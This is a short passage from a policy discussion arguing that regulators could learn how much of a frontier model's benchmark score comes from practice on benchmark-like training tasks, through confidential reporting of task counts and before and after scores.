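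Requiring companies to report an indicator would help with inflated scores only if the indicator covered training. None of the indicators that Toner and colleagues list would show how many benchmark-like tasks a model has practiced on. Yet an employee of a frontier company said at their workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new training environments. A company could confidentially give a regulator the number of such tasks and its models' scores before and after training on them. The regulator could then judge how much of a high score to attribute to practice, without publishing anything that would help a competitor.
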